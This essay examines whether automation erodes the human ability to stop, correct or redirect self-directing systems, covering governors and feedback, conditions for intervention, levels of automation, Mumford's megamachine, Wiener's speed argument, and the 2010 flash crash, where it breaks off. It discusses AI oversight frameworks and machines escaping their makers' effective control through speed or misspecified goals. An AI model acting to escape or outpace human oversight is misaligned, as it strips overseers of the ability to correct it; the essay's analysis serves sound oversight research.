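# Whether automation erodes the human ability to intervene in and redirect self-directing systems

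## What it takes to intervene in an automatic system

Automation is the use of a machine or a fixed procedure to do work, sensing or decision-making that a person did before. In *Automation*, a book based on radio talks and 1955 lectures, Macmillan traced the word to engineers at the Ford Motor Company, who used it for the automatic transfer of workpieces from one machine to the next. By the time he wrote, people used it for any process in which self-acting devices take over the simpler functions of a human operator, mental as well as physical.

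Some automatic systems correct their own course towards a goal without a person ordering each step. Thermostats and autopilots do this, and on some accounts so do large bureaucracies. Scholars have disagreed since at least the middle of the twentieth century about whether people keep the ability to stop such self-directing systems, correct them or give them new goals. The historian Lewis Mumford, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the political theorist Langdon Winner each argued, for different reasons, that people lose this ability. Engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have often replied that automation moves human control elsewhere or enlarges it. More recently, philosophers and lawyers have asked what "control" could mean when nobody intervenes from moment to moment.

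Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as intervening, and a very old machine illustrates most of what that involves.

### Feedback and the set point

In 1788 James Watt designed the centrifugal governor to control the speed of his steam engine. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* describes how it works. Two lead balls hang on stiff arms from an upright shaft that the engine turns. The faster the engine runs, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. As they rise, a linkage slides a sleeve along the shaft, and the sleeve moves a lever that closes the steam valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The engine soon settles at a steady speed.

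The arrangement has a set point (the desired speed), a sensor (the balls) and a correction (the movement of the valve). Macmillan gives the general rule that when the controlled quantity deviates from the desired value, the controller acts to reduce the deviation. Engineers call this negative feedback. The controller responds to the difference *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the set point and *y* is the measured speed. In the simplest graded design the correction is *K* × *e*, where *K* is a constant that the builder fixes, so a larger deviation produces a larger correction. Many household thermostats are cruder and only switch the heating on or off.

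Feedback matters because it copes with events nobody planned for. Macmillan compares two ways of heating a house. One controller measures the outdoor temperature and burns more fuel when it gets colder. It works only if its builder has allowed for everything, so the house gets cold if someone leaves a window open. The other measures the indoor temperature and adds heat until the house reaches the temperature its owner wants, even if a window is open.

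However, nothing in the loop determines *r*. Watt's engine ran at a constant speed "of the operator's choice", in Kelly's phrase. The operator no longer moved the valve but could still change the speed by adjusting the governor. Engineers call this supervisory control, where a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the moment-to-moment work.

A feedback loop also resists people who try to change it the wrong way. Suppose someone feels too warm in a house with the thermostat at 22 degrees and opens a window. The open window is a disturbance, which the loop is designed to cancel, so the boiler burns more fuel and, if it is powerful enough, brings the room back towards 22. To get a cooler room, the person has to turn down the thermostat or switch the heating off.

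### Stopping, correcting and redirecting

People can intervene in a running system in at least three ways. They can stop it, correct one action without changing the goal, or redirect it by giving it a different goal. An engine attendant stops the engine by shutting off the steam, corrects it by easing the valve by hand while a heavy load comes on, and redirects it by setting the governor to another speed.

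Stopping an automatic system takes less knowledge than correcting or redirecting it, but may do the most harm. If an engine pumps water out of a mine, stopping it lets the mine flood. To correct a single action, a person has to know what the right action would have been, and has to step in again the next time. Redirecting the system changes every later action, but only within limits the builder has set. A governor can hold an engine at sixty or eighty turns a minute, but no setting will make it limit fuel use, because it has no sensor for fuel.

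People can also keep one of these abilities while losing another. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct it. Yet a person who can adjust the trigger distance or the sensitivity beforehand, and revise them after seeing how the car behaves, still shapes what the car will do. The opposite is just as common. A radiologist may be free to overrule an AI tool's reading of any scan but have no way to change what the tool looks for.

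*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" in a broader sense that includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards, and retraining or redesigning the system. Some of these acts take months and involve more people than the operator. A claim that people "can no longer intervene" is hard to assess if it isn't clear which of these acts they can no longer perform.

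### Noticing, understanding, deciding, acting

Any of these acts requires people to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to know what would help, have the authority to decide, and act effectively and in time.

Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the belt that drives the governor on a mill's steam engine snaps. The balls drop, just as they would if the engine were running slowly, so the steam valve opens wide and the engine races.

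- The attendant is at the far end of the building and hears nothing. He would have known what to do.
- He hears the change in pitch at once but takes it for a lighter load, and waits for the governor to deal with it.
- He sees the broken belt and knows the engine must stop, but only the foreman may stop the mill, and the foreman is out.
- He has the foreman's permission and his hand on the main valve, and the valve has rusted open.

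Macmillan opens his book with a fable about the last kind of failure. A Hindu sage makes clay servants that grow, and he turns them back to dust by writing DEAD on their foreheads. One day he forgets, and when he realises his mistake, the servant is too tall for him to reach and kills him. The sage has noticed the problem, knows the remedy and needs nobody's permission, but he acts too late. Wiener's argument also starts from machines that act before people can judge what the machines are doing.

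An intervention needs all four conditions at once, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three. Strength in one condition also does not make up for the absence of another. A louder alarm would have helped the attendant who was out of earshot, but not the one with the rusted valve.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) divide the requirements slightly differently. They hold that effective human oversight requires causal power over the system, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers both noticing and understanding. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference, which they contrast with "pseudo-options" such as a stop button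 that does not work, or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. They do not list authority separately, though Baum and Laux name it alongside capacities and information.

Self-control and fitting intentions concern the person more than the machine. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They treat this as a lapse of self-control; in the mill it would appear as a failure to notice. The four conditions cover only whether a person can intervene, so they leave out intentions. An attendant with a grudge against the owner may be able to stop the engine and still let it wreck itself.

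### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe automation by degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels range from the person doing everything without the computer's help to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system might automate nearly all of the information gathering but hardly any of the choosing.

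Scales of this kind are now used well beyond undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places the standard levels of driving automation in the same tradition and adopts a five-level scale for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The user directs every action at level 1, but by level 4 the agent consults the user only for approval in specified risky situations.

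The scale measures how much the machine does, so a high level does not by itself mean that people have lost the ability to intervene. The change that matters most for intervention comes in the middle of the scale, between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and goes ahead if there is no veto. Baum and Laux call the approval a gate and the veto a switch, and they argue that the human's role changes in kind, not just in degree, between the two levels. A level 6 system will act even if the person has fallen asleep, whereas a level 5 system will wait for approval.

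That makes the gate sound safer, and sometimes it is. But Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them provides no oversight, even though the process requires their approval. They think a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better. Much also depends on details that the level leaves out, such as how long the person has to veto a decision. Level 6 covers both a two-second window and a two-day window, but only the longer one leaves time to read the file.

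### Operator, organisation, society

The attendant in the mill is an operator, the person who watches a particular automated system and is supposed to take over when it fails. Operators can become less skilled, less attentive or less aware of what the machine is currently doing. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

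The organisation that runs the system can also lose the ability to intervene, even if its operators are conscientious, because it decides how much practice they get. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a firm whose staff check work using an automatic checker. Extra human skill adds less when a better checker is working, so a firm that minimises its expected costs pays for less skill. In the paper's numerical illustration, the firm with the most informative checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. A firm with a less informative checker detects 75 percent when the checker first fails. These figures come from a model, not a real firm. The decision makers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the result does not depend on complacency.

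Organisations also hold powers that operators never had. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects one patient's report, from systemic oversight, where a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. They add a compliance layer, where an officer can order the retraining. Redirection usually happens in these two slower layers. A hospital could therefore have alert radiologists and still be unable to change a tool it rents from a supplier.

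A society's dependence on an automatic system can also make it harder to intervene. Kelly remarks that if steam engines had lacked self-regulation, it would have taken every worker they displaced to mind them. Once a country has thousands of engines with governors, it no longer has enough workers to run them all without governors. Any one owner can still shut down a mill for a week, but the country cannot shut all its mills without running short of what they make. This dependence, which is Winner's subject, can grow even where every operator remains competent and every stop valve works.

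### What erosion is measured against

Whether an ability has eroded depends on what it is compared with. People's current ability can be compared with what they did manually before automation, or with what they now need to do when the system fails or goes wrong, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

In colonoscopies, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of their work is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, discussed by Gan and Gan, found that after several centres introduced AI-assisted detection, this rate in procedures done *without* AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may explain part of the drop. We can't judge whether 22.4 percent is too low until someone sets the rate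 doctors must reach when the AI is unavailable.

Gan and Gan want organisations to specify the error they must catch, work out what evidence remains if the usual checker is lost, and ask whether their people's skill will last until help arrives or new training takes effect. A team may need more skill at the time of the failure than the task requires, because skill can decline during the wait. If skill declines by 10 percent each period and new training takes four periods to count, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must begin with 1.372 units.

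Comparing people's skills with those of the past can exaggerate a loss, since people drop many skills they will not need again. It can also hide a loss, because automation changes the task. Parasuraman and colleagues note that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can bring new demands for coordination. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases in which oversight matters most. An operator could be as skilled as any predecessor and still fall short, because the machine leaves the hard cases to the operator.

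Some systems have never been run by hand, so people's ability to intervene in them can only be judged against what the task demands now. As early as 1955, Macmillan described military equipment that nobody could conceivably operate without automatic control. Kelly's steam engines, taken together, are a similar case.

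## Mumford's argument that automatic systems shut out human correction

Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of cities and technology, worried less about the attendant at the steam valve than about the organisation that employs him. Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that large centralised systems had always depended on people who might refuse to obey, and that automation was now removing those people. By "technics" he meant tools and machines together with the way people organise work around them. His argument goes roughly like this:

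1. Centralised systems used to need the labour of people who had purposes of their own and sometimes disobeyed.
2. Automation does that labour without them.
3. Authority then passes from any identifiable ruler to the system itself, which traps even the people who manage it.
4. The system gives everyone a share of its goods on condition that nobody asks for anything it does not supply, so most people consent.
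5. Unless people cut the system back, they will lose the ability to use it for ends of their own.

Mumford's conclusion is mainly about redirection. He feared that nobody would be able to give the whole system a different purpose, even if technicians could still correct its faults.

### Two kinds of technics

Mumford began by defining democracy as giving final authority to the whole community rather than to any group or institution within it. Experts and organisations may play a useful part, but only with everyone else's permission. He also thought the best life called for increasing self-direction, and he compared giving up one's autonomy every day to a chronic illness.

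He then divided technology into two kinds, which he believed had existed side by side since the late Neolithic period in the Near East. Democratic technics is small in scale and depends mainly on human skill and animal energy. It can include machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer actively directs them. Mumford considered it weak but durable, because many people practised it and it required little.

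Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. These were far more powerful than any village, but they were unstable. Villages resisted them, and even Rome found it expedient to leave conquered peoples much local autonomy once it had collected its taxes. About 90 percent of the population farmed, so mass organisation rarely reached beyond the large towns. A break in communication or a missing link in the chain of command could make the whole structure collapse.

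### Replacing people who could refuse

Disobedience is the weakness that matters most to Mumford's argument. A servomechanism uses feedback to make a machine follow a command, as power steering makes a car's wheels follow the steering wheel. Mumford applied the term to soldiers, clerks and labourers, who he thought made poor servomechanisms because they were "still human enough to harbor purposes" that differed from the system's. He argued that mechanisation, automation and "cybernetic direction" (control by feedback and communication) had at last solved this problem for the people who ran such systems.

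A king who orders a thousand men to burn a village needs most of them to obey, and some may desert, warn the villagers or do the job badly on purpose. If ten technicians who never see the village can do the same damage with a missile, he needs only those ten to obey.

In *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) illustrated how distance and machinery had removed a revulsion that once hindered killing. He wrote that people found Aztec human sacrifices so sickening that priests had to threaten spectators who looked away. The men who controlled nuclear weapons needed no such threats, because they could do their work from underground by pressing a button.

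After describing rulers who have become stronger, Mumford claimed that the new system has no king at its centre, and that its managers and scientists are themselves "trapped by the very perfection of the organization they have invented". They equate the system's success with their own well-being and feel compelled to extend it. Because no visible person issues the commands, there is no one to confront or defy.

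Mumford attributed this to compulsions behind authoritarian technics that existed before the wheel was invented, not to any particular invention. He thought electronics had only provided better means of acting on them.

### The "magnificent bribe"

The ancient systems relied on whips and slavery. Mumford argued that people in the rich democracies of the 1960s submitted without them because the modern system had accepted one democratic principle, that every member of society should share in its goods. In what he called a "magnificent bribe", the system offered food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a small elite had hardly enjoyed before. In return, people had to ask for nothing it did not provide and take everything it did, in the amounts that suited the system.

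Mumford admitted that the goods were real and often admirable, but he objected to what people gave up for them. He asked whether it made sense to trade a few years at Walden Pond, where Thoreau lived in a cabin he had built himself, for a lifetime in Walden Two, the planned community in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel.

The loss of disobedient workers takes away people's power to obstruct the system, while the bribe makes them not want to. A society could have plenty of power to change its institutions and never use it because most people like what they are getting. Mumford did not separate these two effects when he wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

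One of his examples counts against that sentence. He was pleased that childbirth was already moving away from rigid hospital routine and towards methods that gave the initiative back to the mother. These women still used modern medicine, so they had accepted what the system offered, yet they asked for something different and at least partly got it.

### The megamachine

By the time he wrote *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford had largely replaced the term "authoritarian technics" with "megamachine", meaning a centrally directed organisation in which people serve as interchangeable parts. He argued that an army or a pyramid gang was literally a machine in the ordinary technical sense, because it combined separate bodies to perform standardised, repetitive movements. New megamachines differed from old ones in that they relied less on open coercion and more on rewards, and could replace many of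 their human parts.

Chapter 7, "Mass Production and Human Automation", explains what drives the modern version. The blog post *Another Mumford Reading Excerpt, The Pentagon of Power* (2012) reproduces its opening, where Mumford names the five mutually reinforcing parts of his "pentagon": power, property, productivity, profit and publicity. Armed political power secures property, property makes production possible, production in widening markets brings profit, and publicity inflates the standing of the people in charge. Mumford credits the surge of industrial energy after 1750 to factory organisation, which drew on armies, monasteries and government offices, and explicitly denies that the steam engine accounted for it.

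In the same chapter, Mumford gives a better explanation of how such a system could escape control than he does in the 1964 essay. He observed that most appetites have a natural limit, as when overeating causes indigestion, but that the appetite for money has none. When someone asked the financier Jacob Fugger when he would have enough, he replied that he never expected that day to come. Mumford compared this to laboratory monkeys that could stimulate a pleasure centre in their own brains and kept pressing the switch to the point of starvation.

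In engineering terms, Mumford was describing a system with no set point for quantity. Unlike a steam engine with a governor, a firm that aims only at more profit has no level at which it eases off, so a manager has no setting to turn down. Someone would have to add a limit from outside, for example by law.

Mumford's detailed example of automation in this chapter is the scientific journal. Drawing on the historian of science Derek Price, he argued that science automated the production of knowledge, before it had any automatic machinery, by reporting isolated observations in a small standard unit, the scientific paper. Once someone founds a periodical, it has to appear on schedule, so people produce material for it whether or not they have something worth printing.

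The example shows how broadly Mumford used the word "automation". A fixed procedure creates pressure to keep producing, and the editor goes along with it, but no machine replaces the editor. The example also shows a limit of the argument, since an editor can still reject every paper or close the journal. Doing so may have bad consequences, but the editor knows how to do it and has the authority.

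### Computers and the right to decide

Mumford's remarks on computers in the same book are in tension with one another. Loeb's *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, an essay defending Mumford's relevance to digital technology, collects many of them. In the calmer passages, Mumford wrote that people overrated computers. He pointed to the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing and argued that computers could follow programs but not invent new ones from scratch. He wrote that using computers well required their users to keep their own heads, scrutinise the programming and "reserve the right for ultimate decision".

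This is an early version of a demand that later writers developed into the theory of meaningful human control. It is incomplete, since authority alone did not help the attendant whose valve had rusted open. Mumford's demand that people scrutinise the programming partly addresses the need for understanding, but he did not explain how they would notice a problem in time or what they would do about it.

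Elsewhere in the book he was much more alarmed. He imagined a "Central Computer" replacing the divine king, whose eye no action or conversation could escape, and he foresaw the total destruction of autonomy. He added, however, that this future was possible but not determined.

### Cutting the system back

Mumford had attached the same qualification to the 1964 essay, which he called a warning of what may happen, not a prediction of what will. As a remedy, he proposed cutting the whole system back until it permitted "human alternatives, human interventions, and human destinations" for purposes other than the system's own. This goes beyond an emergency stop, since "destinations" suggests that people should be able to choose where the system is going, and "alternatives" suggests that they should have other ways of getting what they need.

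Mumford accepted that this would mean producing less. He wanted people to give up some quantity in exchange for more choice, to move authority from the "mechanical collective" to individuals and small self-governing groups, and above all to curb the drive to extend the system. He gave modest practical examples: cities choked with cars could be redesigned for walking, and people could spend the leisure gained from machines on skilled work that mass production makes unprofitable or impossible. He liked the slogan of the do-it-yourself movement, though he thought the movement had got stuck trying to sell people more machines.

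These examples illustrate "alternatives" fairly well, since someone who can walk to work depends less on the road system. But the examples have less to do with intervening in the systems Mumford feared most. A pedestrian street or a home workshop does not give anyone a way to halt a nuclear weapons programme, and the essay does not describe an institution that could.

### John Glenn's flight

The essay's one example of a person overriding an automatic control is the astronaut John Glenn, who in February 1962 became the first American to orbit the Earth. In Mumford's account, Glenn's automatic controls, "operated from a remote center", malfunctioned, he barely saved his life by taking control himself, and he emerged from the capsule saying "Now let man take over!"

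Mumford gave no source for these words, so they are safer to treat as his version of events than as a quotation from Glenn. The rescue may also have been less desperate than Mumford made it sound. Glenn did turn off the autopilot, but he then had time to try both full manual control of the thrusters and a half-automatic mode called fly-by-wire, in which he chose which way the capsule should point and the equipment calculated how much to fire each thruster. Fly-by-wire held the capsule's position better than full manual control did.

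Even if every detail were right, the flight would be a strange example of Mumford's thesis. Glenn was part of one of the most automated and centrally directed projects of its day, yet he could take over because he noticed the fault, knew how to fly the capsule, had the authority to do so and had working hand controls, and the intervention that worked best was partly automatic.

Glenn also corrected the system without redirecting it, since his flying served a mission that others had set. Mumford called him a "willing agent" of authoritarian technics. An astronaut can keep the power to correct his spacecraft yet have no say in whether his country builds rockets. This is consistent with Mumford's fear but isn't evidence for it.

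### Do the rulers lose control too?

The argument is weakest where it extends its claim about subordinates to rulers. Automation plausibly removes a check on the people in charge, since a ruler with automatic weapons does not have to keep most of an army of ten thousand willing to obey. But if disobedient people used to stop rulers from steering their organisations, removing those people should give rulers more control.

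Mumford seems to have believed both that rulers would gain control and that they would lose it. In a letter that Loeb quotes, he warned that the computer would put people's whole lives "in the hands of those who control the system". In the 1964 essay, nobody controls the system. Rulers might first centralise everything and then lose control of it, but Mumford would have to show how that happens.

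Mumford's texts offer several possible reasons, but the one he stressed most is that managers identify with the system and feel compelled to expand it. This may well be true of many managers, but not wanting to stop is different from being unable to. A new manager, or the same one after a bad scare, might choose differently.

Mumford's more promising reason is that the system's output grows to quantities that "defy assimilation and defeat control". If an organisation produces more reports, products or weapons than anyone can keep track of, the people at the top may not notice what is going wrong or understand how to fix it. This would weaken their ability to intervene, whatever their motives. But Mumford asserted this in a sentence and did not show that it had happened in any particular case.

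War is another reason. In *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford argued that a constant threat of war is the surest way to hold the megamachine's parts together. A government that cut its arsenal while its rival kept building might leave itself exposed, so each could feel unable to stop even if both wanted to. This pressure comes mostly from the rival rather than from automation, and could also arise between two armies armed only with spears.

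Mumford could also have argued, though he did not, that rulers lose some of their own control when automatic systems replace their subordinates. Subordinates who disobey sometimes alert rulers to a mistaken order. An officer who refuses to march into a flooded valley, or a clerk who delays an absurd instruction, gives the ruler a chance to reconsider. An automatic system that carries out every order exactly removes that chance. The ruler can still issue a new order, but may find out too late that one is needed.

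Subordinates block good orders as well as bad ones. Officials may ignore a reform that threatens their jobs, and an army may refuse to stand down. A government trying to redirect such an organisation might prefer one that obeyed. Whether automation helps or hinders the people at the top therefore depends on whether subordinates blocked bad orders more often than good ones, and on whether anything else would alert leaders to their mistakes. Mumford does not answer either question in his history of kings and villages.

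### Critics and a defender

When *The Pentagon of Power* came out, many reviewers complained of its pessimism. A *New York Times* reviewer called Mumford "our most distinguished flagellator". Pessimism is a weak objection by itself, since a pessimistic warning can be correct.

The New York Review of Books published more substantial criticism in November 1970. The reviewer welcomed the book and shared Mumford's concern that people can transform the world far more effectively than they can control the forces they use. He objected that Mumford's argument persuades mainly those who already agree with it and treats the worries of comfortable Americans as universal. He suggested that few people in India or Indonesia would worry about an economy that force-fed its consumers. Mumford was sure that industrial technology had brought much smaller net gains than people thought, but most of the world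 believed the opposite and had reasons to.

The reviewer also accused Mumford of forgetting how bad life had been before industry. No pre-industrial society had abolished famine or early death on a large scale for long. This matters for Mumford's remedy because cutting back a productive system may lead to deaths in a poor country, even if a rich one may lose some unnecessary goods. Mumford never specified how much to cut or who should bear the loss.

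The review's most useful point about control is its comparison of scientists with farmers in the Great Slump of the 1930s. Farmers made the slump worse by selling more crops into a market that already had too many. Blaming individual farmers would be pointless, because one who held back would not have changed the price. The remedy was political, since governments could support prices and limit output. The reviewer thought the same applied to scientists, because if the most conscientious refused to take part, less scrupulous people would replace them.

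This clarifies the claim that the system traps its own managers. Even if nothing specially compels them, each manager may be unable to change the system's course alone, though all of them together, or a government acting for them, may still be able to. This point also qualifies what Mumford wrote about disobedience, because refusal is a weak check when an organisation can easily replace whoever refuses, even if it has no machines.

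The reviewer's final complaint was that Mumford offered no actual alternative. Mumford called for "something like a spontaneous religious conversion" and promised that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open as soon as people chose to walk out. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, also thought that comparisons with a religious crisis overlooked how poorly people understand the technology they have made. The image of the gates is hard to reconcile with the rest of Mumford's case, because people who can leave whenever they choose can still redirect the system and have lost only the will to do so.

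Loeb defends Mumford on both counts. He points out that Mumford was not a defeatist and compared himself to the prophet Jonah, who warned the people of Nineveh so that they would change their ways. Mumford said he would die happy if his tombstone could call him "an absolute fool" whose predictions had all failed. Loeb also argues that Mumford's picture of an all-seeing computer fits present-day technology companies and state surveillance remarkably well. That is a fair point in Mumford's favour, but surveillance is evidence that organisations have gained power over individuals, not that the people who run them have lost control.

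More importantly, Loeb revises the idea of the bribe. He thinks it works when a technology is new and attractive, and that something closer to blackmail takes over once people are aware of the drawbacks. Someone may dislike a social network but stay because leaving would mean losing touch with friends and events. This helps explain why people do not simply walk out through Mumford's gates. Each person who leaves alone loses something, and loses more if everyone else stays.

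However, Loeb stretches the idea so far that it is hard to test. He argues that choosing between rival platforms is still a choice within the megamachine, and that the system can absorb minor criticisms and use them to improve. On this view, successful and failed reforms both count as signs of the system's strength. Mumford's own term has a similar problem. It covers ancient Egypt's pyramid builders, Stalin's Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War, although people in these societies had very different chances of removing their rulers or changing their policies. Americans could vote a government out of office, which no subject of the pharaohs could do, and a theory about losing the power to intervene has to account for that difference.

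## Wiener's argument from speed and intelligence, and the replies to it

Mumford asserted that a system's output could grow until people could no longer control the system, but he did not explain how. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had already offered an explanation that applies to a single machine as well as to an organisation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.

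Wiener argued that people may be too slow to correct a machine that is faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. He was attacking the common reassurance that, because people built the machine, nothing can come out of it that they did not put in, and they can therefore interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. He granted that people could perhaps work out, sooner or later, how any machine they build behaves, but "later" might mean long after the machine has completed its task. They could then criticise the machine in theory, but their criticism would be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

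### The time condition

Wiener compared the person in charge of a self-directing machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up without reliable information about the body's position. Wiener thought this could disable someone as badly as paralysis. Similarly, a person may have a working switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

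Wiener's argument adds a time limit to the four conditions for intervening. Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting must together take less time than the harm does:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*

Strictly, *T* runs out when nobody can still prevent the harm, which may be well before the harm occurs. Wiener's example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to see the wall, recognise it, decide to stop and press the brake. The car travels 45 metres before the driver brakes. If the brakes then slow it by 7.5 metres a second every second, it travels another 60 metres before stopping, for a total of 105 metres.

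Now suppose fog hides the wall until it is 90 metres away. The driver must brake at least 60 metres before the wall, so *T* is the time the car takes to cover the first 30 metres, which is one second. The driver needs 1.5 seconds, so the car starts braking half a second too late. It hits the wall at 15 metres a second, even though the driver is alert and the brakes work.

The driver could have met the condition by driving more slowly. At 15 metres a second, the same car stops in 37.5 metres, including reaction time. An automatic brake that reacts in a tenth of a second would also have avoided the crash, since it could stop the car from full speed in 63 metres. A fast machine may therefore be the only solution to the problem Wiener describes, even though the problem arises because machines act faster than people.

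Wiener's example of a bottle factory involves no great speed. The factory is programmed for maximum productivity and fills its warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he may be bankrupt. He could have given the order to stop in a minute. Nearly all of the delay was in noticing the problem, and a monthly count of unsold stock would have removed most of it. The danger therefore depends on how quickly harm builds up compared with how quickly people learn of it, so a slow machine can be as dangerous as a fast one if reporting is even slower.

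Delay can also come from not knowing the remedy. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water. He can see the water rising, but he nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before finding it.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they must be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated the risk with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He worried most about war, because nobody can train a machine on a series of actual nuclear wars and its programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants,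 the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

### Machines that learn

Wiener's evidence that understanding lags behind performance was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move with a formula such as *w*₁ × (pieces gained) + *w*₂ × (mobility) + ..., and plays the move with the highest score. The programmer fixes the weights (*w*₁, *w*₂ and so on) in advance, so an opponent soon learns the program's habits. The IBM program also reviewed the record of past games, found which weights best matched the games that were won, and used those from then on.

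Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the man who had written it. He concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener's claim goes too far, because a programmer who loses to the program at checkers can still stop it, change its list of factors or give it another game to play. But the programmer can no longer predict its next move, or explain it without a good deal of study. Wiener put this better elsewhere in the article, where he wrote that automatic programming leaves both designer and operator without an effective understanding of many stages of the machine's reasoning. That understanding matters when someone has to judge an odd-looking move while the machine is still running, which no one needs to do in checkers because the worst that can happen is a lost game.

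### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and it has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, it produces nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

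This is a good answer to part of what Wiener wrote. Wiener compared machines to slaves and warned that the novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy, in which machines come to dominate people, was drawing nearer. Readers could easily have pictured a machine that wanted power. Newspapers covered the dispute in those terms. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains will not take over the world.

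But Wiener's time condition does not require the machine to have a will. In his bottle factory example, the only intentions are the owner's, and the factory bankrupts him by carrying them out. Samuel restated the premise, described at the start of Wiener's article, that people put into a machine everything that comes out of it. He did not defend the inference Wiener had rejected, that people can therefore step in at any time.

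Wiener himself had accepted something close to Samuel's premise. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted Wiener as writing in 1952 that the machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness", meaning that people do not think hard enough about what they can safely leave to machines.

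Samuel also concedes more than he seems to have realised when he writes of subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can be the source of everything a machine does without being able to foresee it. His checkers program derived its weights by rules he had written, but he could not have predicted the weights.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962), and in 1981 he wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified because computers had done so much good. Wiener could have agreed with this last point, since his argument was about what happens when something goes wrong. In the same 1981 comments, Samuel listed the increase in computers' speed among the developments that Wiener had failed to foresee in 1952.

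### The crash of 6 May 2010

Events in the American stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 tested the speed argument. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Their staffs wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an automatic program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. The company had made an earlier sale of similar size partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price,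 and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few buyers were keeping the contracts. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds and more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

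At 2:45:28, Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

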